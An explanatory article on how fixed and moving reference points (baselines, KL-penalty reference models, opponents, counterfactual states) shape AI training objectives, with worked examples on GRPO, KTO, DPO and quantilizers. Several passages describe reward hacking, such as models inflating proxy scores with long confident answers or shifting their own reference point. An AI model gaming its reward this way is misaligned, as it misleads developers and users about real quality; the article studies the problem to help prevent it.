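# How fixed and moving reference points shape alignment objectives

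## What a reference point does in a training objective

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems behave as their designers and users intend. Much of that effort goes into training objectives, the numerical scores that training pushes a system to raise. Many of these objectives compare the system's behavior with something else, called a reference point. For example, a language model scores higher when a judge prefers its answer to another model's, or lower when it writes unlike an earlier copy of itself. A robot scores lower when the room ends up different from how it would have looked had the robot stayed switched off. Some reference points stay fixed throughout training and others move. Moving a reference point sometimes changes what the system is optimized for.

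### Policies, rewards and proxies

Most of these objectives come from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward for each, and adjusts itself to get higher rewards. The system acts according to its policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every available action in every situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on training language models from human judgments, starts with the example of a thermostat whose target is 70°F. The situation is the room's temperature, the actions are "heater on" and "heater off", and a sensible policy assigns probability 1 to "heater on" whenever the room is colder than 70°F.

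For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is usually a whole response. The policy, written π(y|x), gives the probability that the model answers prompt x with response y. Training repeatedly changes the model's parameters, and therefore π. Engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training, and many of the reference points in use are old checkpoints.

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so training uses a proxy reward in place of the true reward, which is the quality the designers want. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) considers three proxies: a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which answers people prefer; a fixed rule, such as a check that the final answer to a math problem is correct; and a second language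 model acting as judge. Under enough optimization, a proxy and the true reward can diverge. Lambert describes the typical pattern, in which the proxy score keeps rising while real quality peaks and then declines. Models learn to write long, confident answers that are no more helpful than their earlier short ones, or to repeat rare words that happen to raise the reward model's score.

Even the definition of this failure needs a reference point. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) first picks a base policy and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward over that policy's behavior. Reward hacking then means that a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) writes the condition as

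J(π, R_true) < J(π_ref, R_true)

where J is the expected reward and π_ref the base policy. In a driving task, typical human drivers can serve as the base policy, and a car that drives worse than they do while scoring well on the proxy is hacking its reward. Swap in a base policy of reckless drivers and the same car may pass.

### Distance and preference

To say how far a policy has moved from another model, one needs a measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

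KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The sum runs over all possible responses, and each log ratio counts in proportion to how often the policy gives that response. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives each half the time, and the policy has moved to 90% A and 10% B. Then

KL = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

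The KL divergence is zero only when the two models agree exactly. Swapping the two models in the formula gives 0.511 instead of 0.368, so it is not strictly a distance, though Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that practitioners still say "KL distance". Real models have too many possible responses to sum over, so engineers sample some from the policy and average the difference between the two models' log-probabilities.

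Preferences call for different arithmetic. The win rate of a policy π against another model μ is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers π's response:

W(π, μ) = E[ P(y beats y′ | x) ], with y sampled from π and y′ from μ

Here E stands for the average over prompts and responses. Suppose the judge prefers A to B 60% of the time and splits evenly between identical answers. In comparisons between the 90/10 policy and the 50/50 model, the policy produces A and the model produces B 45% of the time, the reverse happens 5% of the time, and both produce the same answer the other 50%. The policy's win rate is therefore 0.45 · 0.6 + 0.05 · 0.4 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.54.

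A win rate is always measured against something, and evaluations based on preference data can't avoid this. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) require an evaluation to score a response higher if the judge is more likely to prefer it, and to weight each comparison by how often it occurs. They prove that only win rates, or versions that first rescale the preference probabilities, meet both requirements.

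A reward model nevertheless gives each response a score of its own, with no second response in sight. What permits this is the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that preference probabilities depend only on differences between scores:

P(y beats y′ | x) = σ( r(x,y) − r(x,y′) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Under this assumption, if judges prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7, they must prefer A to C with probability 0.778, as Zhang and Ranganath calculate. (The odds multiply, so 1.5 times 2.33 gives odds of 3.5 to 1, or a probability of 0.778.) Real judges may not follow this rule, and may even prefer C to A, which makes their preferences circular. No set of scores can reproduce such preferences, which are called intransitive.

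### Four jobs for a reference point

The simplest job is subtraction. Many training procedures use r − b in place of the reward r, where b is some typical reward, and change the policy by an amount proportional to

(r(x,y) − b) · ∇ ln π(y|x)

The second factor is the change in the model's parameters that makes response y more likely. If four responses to one prompt have rewards 2, 4, 6 and 8 and nothing is subtracted, each response's update pushes its own probability up, even for the worst one. With b set to the average, 5, the best response gets +3 and the worst gets −3. Designers subtract b to make training less noisy. Lambert lists several ways to compute it, including the average over a batch of responses, a moving average over time, and a "leave-one-out" average that omits the response being scored. For the response with reward 8, the leave-one-out average gives b = 4 and a result of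 +4.

A reference point can also be a model that the policy has to stay near. The objective then carries a KL penalty of strength β:

E[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

If response A earns a reward of 1 and response B earns 0, moving the policy from the reference model's 50/50 split to 90/10 in favor of A raises the expected reward by 0.4 and adds a penalty of 0.368 · β. At β = 0.1 the penalty is about 0.04, so the move improves the objective. At β = 2 the penalty is about 0.74, which exceeds the gain, so the policy would do better to stay at 50/50. The best policy for a given β has an exact formula, which reweights the reference model. The penalty is useful because the reward model is only a proxy, and developers usually train it on responses from the initial model. Ackermann and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is still accurate.

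In a contest the reference point is a model to beat, and the objective is the win rate itself:

maximize W(π, μ)

μ is the opponent if it supplies the competing responses during training, and the comparison model if it supplies them in a test afterwards. The formula is the same in both cases, but only an opponent shapes the policy directly. For example, a laboratory that reports a 54% win rate for its new chatbot against last year's has used last year's chatbot as a comparison model.

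Finally, the reference point may be no model at all but a state of the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, study agents that complete a task while causing needless damage along the way. They subtract a penalty from the task reward:

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here s_t is the actual state at step t, a_t the agent's action, s′ the baseline state, and d a measure of how far the actual state deviates from the baseline. The baseline is often the counterfactual state that would have resulted from some default behavior, usually doing nothing. Consider an agent whose task is to remove a computer virus, and let d count the deleted files that would still exist had the agent done nothing. With β = 0.1, wiping three family photographs incurs a penalty of 0.3. Deleting the infected file also incurs a penalty of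 0.1, so the reward for the task must be large enough to outweigh it. Krakovna and colleagues similarly note that the reward for making an omelette must outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs.

The terminology in this literature is confusing. Authors use "baseline" for the subtracted quantity b, the reference model and the counterfactual state. Zhang and Ranganath call the model to beat an "anchor".

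### Fixed and moving reference points

A reference point is fixed if it stays the same for as long as the objective is in use. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard example, the reference model, as a frozen snapshot, usually from just after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and before any reinforcement learning. A reference point is moving if it changes during training or, for an agent acting in the world, from one step of a task to the next.

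Changing the reference can greatly change a policy's score even when its behavior stays the same. The 90/10 policy has a divergence of 0.368 from the 50/50 reference model. If a later checkpoint that answers 80% A and 20% B replaces that reference, the same policy's divergence falls to 0.037, which cuts its penalty to a tenth.

Each of the four jobs has fixed and moving versions.

| Job | Fixed version | Moving version | What moves it |
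|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity subtracted from the reward | A constant | The average reward of the policy's latest responses | The system's own behavior |
| Model to stay near | A checkpoint from before reinforcement learning | A fresh copy of the policy after every thousand updates | The designer's schedule |
| Model to beat | One released model | An opponent that trains against the policy | The system's own behavior, through the opponent's training |
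| State of the world | The state at the start of the task | The state that would now hold had the agent done nothing | Outside events |

A reference point's movement is easiest to see when the designer schedules it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a procedure that retrains the reward model at intervals as the policy changes. After each retraining, the reward model is most accurate near the newer policy, so the procedure moves the reference model there too. Replacing the reference model with the current policy during training is a reference reset. The designer chooses when to reset, but the new reference model depends on how training has changed the policy by then.

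A reference point can move because of events that happen regardless of what the agent does. If another program deletes temporary files while the virus remover is running, those files are also missing from the do-nothing baseline, so the agent receives no penalty for their loss. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated sushi restaurant with this kind of change, and a companion environment with a vase on a conveyor belt.

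The system's own behavior can move a reference point without anyone scheduling it. For example, the average reward of recent responses rises as the responses improve. Some procedures replace that average with a critic, a separate network that predicts how much reward the policy will earn. Besta and colleagues explain that engineers have to keep retraining the critic because the policy keeps changing. Side-effect penalties can also use a baseline that moves with the agent's behavior. One baseline in Krakovna and colleagues' paper is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action, so it already includes the effects of every earlier action.

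Reference points of this last kind are becoming more common in language model training. According to Lambert's lecture, the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large language models from 2026, have no KL penalty toward a reference model. Instead, they limit how far the policy can move from the version of itself that generated the current batch of responses, and that version is at most slightly out of date.

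Changing β does not move the reference point. In the first work to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models, an automatic controller raised β when the policy's divergence from the reference model was above a target and lowered it when the divergence was below the target. This changed the penalty per unit of divergence while the reference model stayed fixed.

An objective can be written as F(π, c), where π is the policy and c is the reference point. If the same policy scores highest for every value of c, moving the reference point changes the scores but not the goal. If the best policy depends on c, moving c changes which behavior training selects for, possibly without anyone having decided on the change. When the system's own behavior sets c, the system may be able to raise its score either by acting better or by shifting the reference point.

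## When the reference point cancels out

Designers can subtract almost any number from the reward, and change that number after every update, without changing what training optimizes on average. Similarly, under the Bradley-Terry model, the best response is the same whichever opponent it has to beat. Both results depend on conditions that common training methods break.

### Subtracting a baseline

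Training averages (r(x,y) − b) · ∇ ln π(y|x) over the policy's responses. Let b depend on the prompt (or, for a robot, on the current state) but not on the response. Then the part of the average that contains b is

Σ_y π(y|x) · b(x) · ∇ ln π(y|x) = b(x) · Σ_y ∇π(y|x) = b(x) · ∇1 = 0

The first step holds because ∇ ln π equals ∇π/π. The second holds because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the model's parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

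Suppose a policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of response A over response B, and gives each response half the time. The gradient of ln π is then +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. A earns a reward of 10 and B earns 9. If no reference point is subtracted from the reward, sampling A changes the parameter by +5 and sampling B changes it by −4.5, for an average of +0.25. Subtracting a reference point of b = 9.5 makes both changes +0.25. With b = 100, the changes are −45 and +45.5, and the average is still +0.25.

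So b affects only the noise, but its effect can be large. Han and Hu (2026) note in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that the average reward is not generally the least noisy choice. The best b gives more weight to responses with large gradients. Longer responses have larger gradients and often different rewards, so the plain average may be far from the best b.

The proof still holds if b changes over time, as long as b does not depend on the response whose reward it adjusts. For example, b can be a moving average of past rewards. It can also be a critic's prediction, however inaccurate, if the critic is used only to supply b.

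### Averages over a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training models on problems with checkable answers, comes close to breaking that condition. For each prompt, it samples a group of G responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced a variant, Dr. GRPO, that keeps the subtraction but drops the division. In both, the average includes each response's own reward, so b depends on that response.

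The damage is small and easy to calculate. If b_i is the leave-one-out average for response i, then

r_i − (group average) = (G − 1)/G · (r_i − b_i)

In the earlier group of four responses, every value shrinks to three quarters of its size, which is why the best one got +3 instead of +4. According to *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026), the expected update for a group of G responses is (G − 1)/G times the true gradient. A slightly higher learning rate makes up for this.

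A single learning rate can correct for this shrinkage only if every group has the same size. *Dr. Kernel* (2026), which trains models to write code for graphics processors over several rounds of feedback, forms a separate group at each round. If some attempts end early, later groups are smaller and their gradients shrink more. Using the leave-one-out average avoids the problem.

Many training runs do more harm by discarding groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, since those offer no contrast to learn from. With groups of two (G = 2), every remaining group has one right and one wrong answer, so the average is always 0.5 and the right answer always gets +0.5. On a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time, comparing the right answer with the true success rate would have given it +0.9. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that this underestimate affects right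 answers on every prompt that the model solves less than half the time. With right-or-wrong rewards, the average update for each prompt still raises the success rate on that prompt, but some prompts get more weight than they otherwise would.

The proof also assumes that the responses come from the policy itself. Large training systems often generate them with a slightly older copy of the model, then multiply each response's update by the ratio of the two models' probabilities. Some ratios become enormous, so engineers cap them, and Han and Hu show that the cap breaks the cancellation. Suppose the older copy gives A 20% of the time and the current policy gives it 50% of the time. The ratios are 2.5 for A and 0.625 for B, and the terms that multiply b add up to

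0.2 · 2.5 · 0.5 − 0.8 · 0.625 · 0.5 = 0

With ratios capped at 2, the sum is −0.05. Adding 10 points to every reward now changes the average update by −0.5, toward B, although B's reward has not risen relative to A's. Subtracting the group average removes any such constant before it affects the update. Han and Hu prove that this is enough when the ratios apply to whole responses. When they apply to single tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time), a bias generally remains, and removing it requires a further correction to the gradients.

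### An opponent that drops out

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that response y beats response y′ are r(x,y) − r(x,y′). If the policy maximizes its average log-odds of winning, the opponent enters the objective only as −E[r(x,y′)]. This term acts like a baseline because the policy can't change it, so the policy maximizes average reward whether the opponent is weak or strong.

Zhang and Ranganath prove a broader version, which covers all the win rates and rescaled win rates that meet their requirements for an evaluation. These have the form

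E[ h( P(y beats y′ | x) ) ], with y sampled from π and y′ from μ

where h is some strictly increasing function and μ the model to beat. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, every h and every μ lead to the same best policy, which always gives a highest-scoring response. The reason is that σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)) rises with r(x,y) whatever y′ is. In the earlier Bradley-Terry example, A has the highest win rate against all three responses:

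| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.778 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.222 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

A KL penalty partly undoes this. The best policy under a penalty multiplies each response's probability in the reference model by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1, so it depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order. Suppose the score is the win probability, β is 0.1, and the reference model gives A and B equally often. Against an opponent that always answers B, A's score is 0.1 higher than B's, and the best policy gives A 2.7 times as often as B. Against one that always answers C, the gap is only 0.078 and the ratio falls to 2.2. The best policy therefore depends on the opponent when the score is the win probability. If the score is instead the log-odds of winning, the opponent cancels completely and the ratio is about 58 in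 both cases.

### Division and saturation

Subtraction is harmless because the effect of the subtracted term averages to zero. This reasoning does not apply to GRPO's other step, dividing by the group's standard deviation. Dividing every reward by the same number would only change the step size, but the standard deviation differs from prompt to prompt.

When rewards are right-or-wrong and a prompt's success rate is p, the rewards in a large group have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so GRPO's average update for the prompt is ∇p/√(p(1 − p)). Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, point out that this is the gradient of 2 · arcsin(√p). GRPO therefore raises the average of 2 · arcsin(√p) over prompts, while Dr. GRPO raises the average success rate. GRPO gives a small gain in success rate a weight of 2 on a prompt with a 50% success rate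 and about 4.6 on a prompt at 5% or 95%.

An update can raise GRPO's objective while lowering the average success rate. Suppose the success rate falls from 50% to 47% on one prompt and rises from 5% to 7% on another. The average falls, but GRPO weights the 2-point gain by 4.6 and the 3-point loss by 2, so its objective rises (2 · 4.6 is more than 3 · 2).

How often this matters depends on how many prompts the model almost always or almost never solves. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, used Big-Math, a set of 215,608 math problems that records how often a small Llama model solved each one in 64 tries. They calculated how much of the total update would go to problems with success rates below 10% or above 90%. Assuming very large groups, the share was 13.9% without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with the usual group size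 of 8, the gap was much smaller, with shares of 14.3% without the division and 17.0% with it. This is because a small group's answers to these problems are often all right or all wrong, which leaves no contrast between them.

In the same simulation, the quarter of problems that were hardest at the start reached an average success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. This shows that GRPO is faster on hard problems, but each simulated problem had its own parameter, so the simulation can't show what happens when progress on one problem hurts another. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* trained real language models and found that Dr. GRPO kept wrong answers much shorter. This is probably because Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by response length.

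Davis and Recht argue against worrying too much about the choice of objective. If the model is flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly, both objectives have the same optimum, with all the probability on right answers. They compare the choice to that between two standard loss functions for classification, where the better one varies by task. They are right about the optimum, but a model that can't solve everything, or whose training stops early, doesn't reach it. In those cases, the weights affect which prompts the model learns to solve.

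Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed, fails to cancel its reference point for a different reason. It learns from single responses that people have marked as desirable or undesirable. Its inspiration is prospect theory, the psychological theory that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, with diminishing sensitivity further away. Leaving out constants for steepness and weight, KTO gives each example the value

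- σ(u − z) if the response is desirable
- σ(z − u) if it is undesirable

Here u = ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) measures how much more likely the response is under the policy than under the reference model, which stays fixed. The reference value z is KL(π ‖ π_ref), the average of u over the policy's own responses, so it moves as the policy changes.

The reference value z affects the gradient because σ is an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends, and its slope determines how strongly each example affects the policy. If σ were a straight line, z would drop out of the gradient just as b does. For two desirable responses with u = 0.5 and u = 3, the slopes are 0.235 and 0.045 when z = 0, so the first response counts about five times as much as the second. When z = 3, the slopes are 0.070 and 0.25, so the second counts more than three times as much as the first.

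The movement of z can also lower a desirable response's KTO value as that response becomes more likely. In the earlier two-response example, where the reference model is split 50/50, suppose people have marked A as desirable. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) works out this case for a classifier and finds that u − z simplifies to (1 − p) · ln( p/(1 − p) ), where p is the probability of A. This equals 0.277 at p = 0.8, 0.220 at p = 0.9 and 0.046 at p = 0.99. The value falls once p passes about 78%, because z then rises faster than u.

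In practice, training does not stop there. According to *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), implementations treat z as a constant when they compute gradients. The update therefore keeps pushing p up even while the value goes down, so it is no longer gradient ascent on the score as written. Even so, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat direct preference optimization, a popular method that needs pairs of responses.

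### Circular preferences

An opponent can matter far more than a change of weights would suggest. Suppose judges prefer A to B with probability 0.8, B to C with probability 0.8, and C to A with probability 0.6. The win rates are:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | **0.8** | 0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | **0.8** |
| C | **0.6** | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The best reply to A is C, the best reply to B is A, and the best reply to C is B, so the best policy depends on which opponent is fixed. If the opponent is always a copy of the latest policy, the best replies cycle from A to C to B and back to A.

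Fitting a reward model to these preferences moves the dependence into the data, because the top-scoring response depends on which pairs are compared. If the three pairs are equally common in the training set, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the responses by their total wins, which are 1.2 for A, 1.0 for B and 0.8 for C. A policy trained on those scores always answers A and loses to C 60% of the time. If the data contain no comparisons of A with B, the model fits the remaining two pairs perfectly and gives B the top score.

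There is still a policy that no opponent can beat, if it is allowed to mix responses. Let it give A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, and require each response to win exactly half the time against the mixture:

- For A: 0.5a + 0.8b + 0.4c = 0.5, so c = 3b
- For B: 0.2a + 0.5b + 0.8c = 0.5, so a = c
- For C: 0.6a + 0.2b + 0.5c = 0.5, so a = 3b

The probabilities must add up to 1, so they are 3/7, 1/7 and 3/7. This mixture is the game's equilibrium. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) calls such a mixture a von Neumann winner and notes that one exists for any table of pairwise preferences.

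Training a policy against the equilibrium as a fixed opponent would not find the equilibrium. Every response wins half the time against it, so every policy scores 0.5 and the objective doesn't favor any policy over another. For training to reach the equilibrium, the opponent has to change along with the policy, without simply following the latest best reply. Algorithms such as Nash-MD are designed to do this.

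The equilibrium also depends on the assumption that people value a mixture at the average of its parts. Bhatia and colleagues give an example with two driving policies, one comfortable and one fast. Although 60% of people prefer the comfortable one, a majority prefers a half-and-half mixture to either policy, because it does acceptably on both comfort and speed. They report a similar pattern in a user study of simulated driving. A chatbot's win rate is an average over single responses, so the assumption holds by definition in that case. It could still fail for a user who sees hundreds of responses and judges them as a whole.

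### Do real preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model?

The opponent can matter even when preferences aren't circular. Suppose judges prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 70%, and A to C 65%. A beats both B and C, so there is no cycle, and a policy that always answers A is an equilibrium. But B beats C more often than A does, so a laboratory that trains against an opponent much like C will get a model that answers B.

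Evidence on how often this happens is limited. Zhang and Ranganath trained two kinds of predictor on each of two public preference datasets. One was a reward model, which has the Bradley-Terry assumption built in. The other read both responses together and could represent any pattern of preferences, including a circular one.

| Dataset | Reward model's accuracy | Pairwise predictor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
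| Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness data | 81.4% | 85.2% |
| OpenAssistant | 82.8% | 80.5% |

The assumption lowered the score by almost four points on the first dataset and raised it on the second. Zhang and Ranganath expected this, because OpenAssistant's annotators put responses in a single ranking, which rules out cycles. The gap on the Anthropic data is some evidence against the Bradley-Terry model, but not strong evidence about people, because both predictors learned from labels produced by a third model, trained on each dataset to act as the judge. A predictor that reads the two responses together may also be better at imitating a judge that does the same. Other researchers have found cycles in the verdicts of language models acting as judges.

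A misfit this large may not show up in the trained policy. Zhang and Ranganath also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on versions of the win-rate objective, with and without the Bradley-Terry assumption, always using the original model as the opponent. The final win rate had no detectable relationship with whether they made the assumption (p = 0.97), but it was clearly related to how far each run lowered its own loss (p < 0.001). However, their training runs were erratic, with final win rates on the Anthropic data ranging from 34% to 70%, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect of the assumption.

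## Penalties for leaving a fixed reference model

The best policy under a KL penalty is a reweighted copy of the reference model, so the choice of reference affects what training selects for even if the reference never moves, whereas a baseline subtracted from the reward cancels out. Staying close to the reference model still allows large changes in behavior. A policy with a modest KL divergence from the reference can spend half its time giving a response that the reference gives one time in a million.

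### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, training with a KL penalty maximizes

Σ_y π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ_y π(y) · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where the probabilities π(y) must add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. Add the term λ · (Σ_y π(y) − 1) to enforce the constraint, then set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

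r(y) − β · ( ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y), and collecting everything that does not depend on y into a constant Z, gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

In the earlier example, the reference model gives A and B equally often, and A's reward is 1 higher than B's. At β = 2, the best policy gives A 1.65 times as often as B, or 62% of the time. At β = 0.1, it gives A about 22,000 times as often as B.

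The objective can also be written without any KL divergence. Splitting the logarithm, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) does, turns it into

E[ r(y) + β · ln π_ref(y) ] + β · H(π)

where H is the entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. The penalty therefore acts like a reward bonus of β · ln π_ref(y), together with a bonus for variety. At β = 0.1, a response that the reference model gives 10% of the time earns 0.23 more than one it gives 1% of the time.

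The bonus for variety matters because the likelihood of a response under the reference model is a poor proxy for its quality, and training can exploit it. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes a method that gives a bonus to responses whose likelihood under the original model falls within a set range. Without the upper limit, training raised the average log-likelihood from −1.51 to −1.21, but the quality score fell from 3.98 to 3.51 and responses became 60% longer. Without the lower limit, the model satisfied far more of the checkable instructions, but its quality score fell to 2.16.

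### Inherited habits and gaps

If two responses earn the same reward, the factor exp(r/β) is the same for both, so the best policy keeps them in the reference model's proportions at every β. For example, if the reference model uses one method 90 times as often as another that earns the same reward, so does the best policy. If the reference model gives a response zero probability, so does the best policy, however high the reward.

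The same formula limits how reliable the policy can become. Suppose that right answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and the reference model answers a question correctly with probability q. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the best policy's success rate:

σ( ln( q/(1 − q) ) + 1/β )

Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy succeeds 99.6% of the time if the reference model succeeds 1% of the time, but only 2.2% of the time if the reference model succeeds once in a million tries. Lowering β or resetting to a better reference model narrows the gap.

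Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model or penalty term, but it contains the same reference model. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives

r(y) = β · ln( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β · ln Z

The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so β · ln Z drops out. What remains is a loss that engineers can compute directly from pairs of responses, where y_w is the one people preferred and y_l the one they rejected:

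−ln σ( β · ln( π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) ) − β · ln( π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l) ) )

*Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) explains that the quantity inside σ measures how far training has moved the gap between the two responses from its value under the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected response 20 times as often as the preferred one, and training cuts this to twice as often. The loss is the same as if training had moved an even split to 10 to 1 in favor of the preferred response. A policy can therefore have a low DPO loss on a pair and still give the rejected response more often than the preferred one.

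Yamamoto and Kawahara also use a simple bound on how far the best policy can go:

KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ≤ (gain in reward)/β

When the objective subtracts a KL penalty with coefficient β from the reward, the optimal policy's divergence from the reference model is at most the range of the reward divided by β. If the divergence were larger, the penalty would outweigh the gain in reward, and the policy would do better to stay at the reference model. Some researchers argue that preference training can therefore change how a model retrieves its knowledge while leaving the knowledge itself mostly intact. But with rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the bound is 10 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), which leaves room for large changes in behavior.

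### Loss of diversity

Models often give less varied answers after reinforcement learning. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a common pattern on tasks with checkable answers, where accuracy on a single attempt rises but the chance of at least one success in many attempts falls. A KL penalty should help, since it rewards variety and keeps the probability of every response the reference model can give above zero, though that probability may be as small as one in a billion.

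GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the best policy itself usually lacks variety. Small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies a response's probability relative to its rival's by 22,000. When two responses have equal rewards, lowering β does not raise the relative probability of the rarer one.

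Their remedy raises the rewards of good but rare responses. The increase has to cancel the difference in β · ln π_ref to make two equally good responses equally likely. With β = 0.1 and the earlier 90-to-1 preference, the rarer method needs an extra reward of 0.1 · ln 90 = 0.45. In their experiments on language models and models that design molecules, the remedy increased diversity without lowering quality.

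*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) and Li and colleagues instead attribute the loss of diversity to the direction of the usual KL penalty. This penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is called reverse KL and averages the log ratio over the policy's own responses. Forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's responses, so it heavily penalizes a policy that stops giving some of them.

These explanations are compatible because they apply under different conditions. If the policy can represent any distribution, it can reach the exact optimum, and GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis describes how varied that optimum is. Real networks can only approximate it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that when the policy can't match its target, reverse KL favors policies that concentrate on a few responses that are very likely to be right.

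*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization* offers some evidence that the direction of the KL penalty matters. It trains Qwen3 models on math and then on general chat, with a penalty for drifting from the math-trained model. Its proposed method, CoKL, applies forward KL only to correct responses, so the policy can abandon the reference model's mistakes. In the table, 100 means a model kept all its math ability, and 0 means it did as badly as a model trained without a penalty.

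| Penalty during chat training | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 68 | 26 | −340 |
| Forward KL | 71 | 73 | 45 |
| CoKL | 72 | 75 | 46 |

The score of −340 probably exaggerates the damage. The scale divides by how much the unpenalized model forgot, so scores become extreme when that model forgot little. Still, forward KL preserved more at every size.

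In experiments on mathematical reasoning, *PrAg-PO* (2026) found that increasing the penalty coefficient β delayed the collapse of training but substantially lowered accuracy. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that the penalty preserves diversity but somewhat lowers training accuracy, a tradeoff that is worthwhile only if the original model is already capable.

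### How much a small divergence rules out

Suppose the reference model gives a harmful response once in a million times, and the policy gives it half the time while scaling down everything else equally. The KL divergence is

0.5 · ln(0.5/0.000001) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.999999) = 6.56 − 0.35 = 6.2 nats

If a reference model gives a harmful response a probability of one in a million, and training raises that to one half without changing the relative probabilities of the other responses, the KL divergence from the reference is about 6.2 nats. Over a response of 500 tokens, that is about 0.012 nats per token. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.1, the penalty is only 0.62. If every other response earns the same reward, the harmful one needs a proxy reward just 1.38 higher for the policy that maximizes reward minus the penalty to give it half the time.

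A quantilizer limits such changes directly. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in a paper that MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines a quantilizer as a system that ranks outcomes by expected utility and samples from the top fraction q of a base distribution. With q = 0.01, it samples from the best 1% of what the reference model would do and keeps the reference model's relative probabilities within that 1%.

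A quantilizer can make no response more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference model. If the reference model's behavior causes some expected amount of harm, the quantilizer's causes at most 1/q times as much, even if nobody knows which responses are harmful. A quantilizer with q = 1/500 has a KL divergence from the reference model of at most ln 500, or about 6.2 nats. It can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million response to at most one in 2,000, while a policy limited only to the same KL divergence can raise it to one in two.

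*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to agents whose reward signal is wrong in a few states. Suppose 100 states show a high reward, but 5 of them are worthless. An agent that seeks the highest observed reward may settle permanently in a worthless state, while a quantilizing agent, which picks among the 100 at random, gets a good state 95% of the time. The quantilizing agent gives up some observed reward, and its guarantee can be much weaker in environments where it has to travel between good states.

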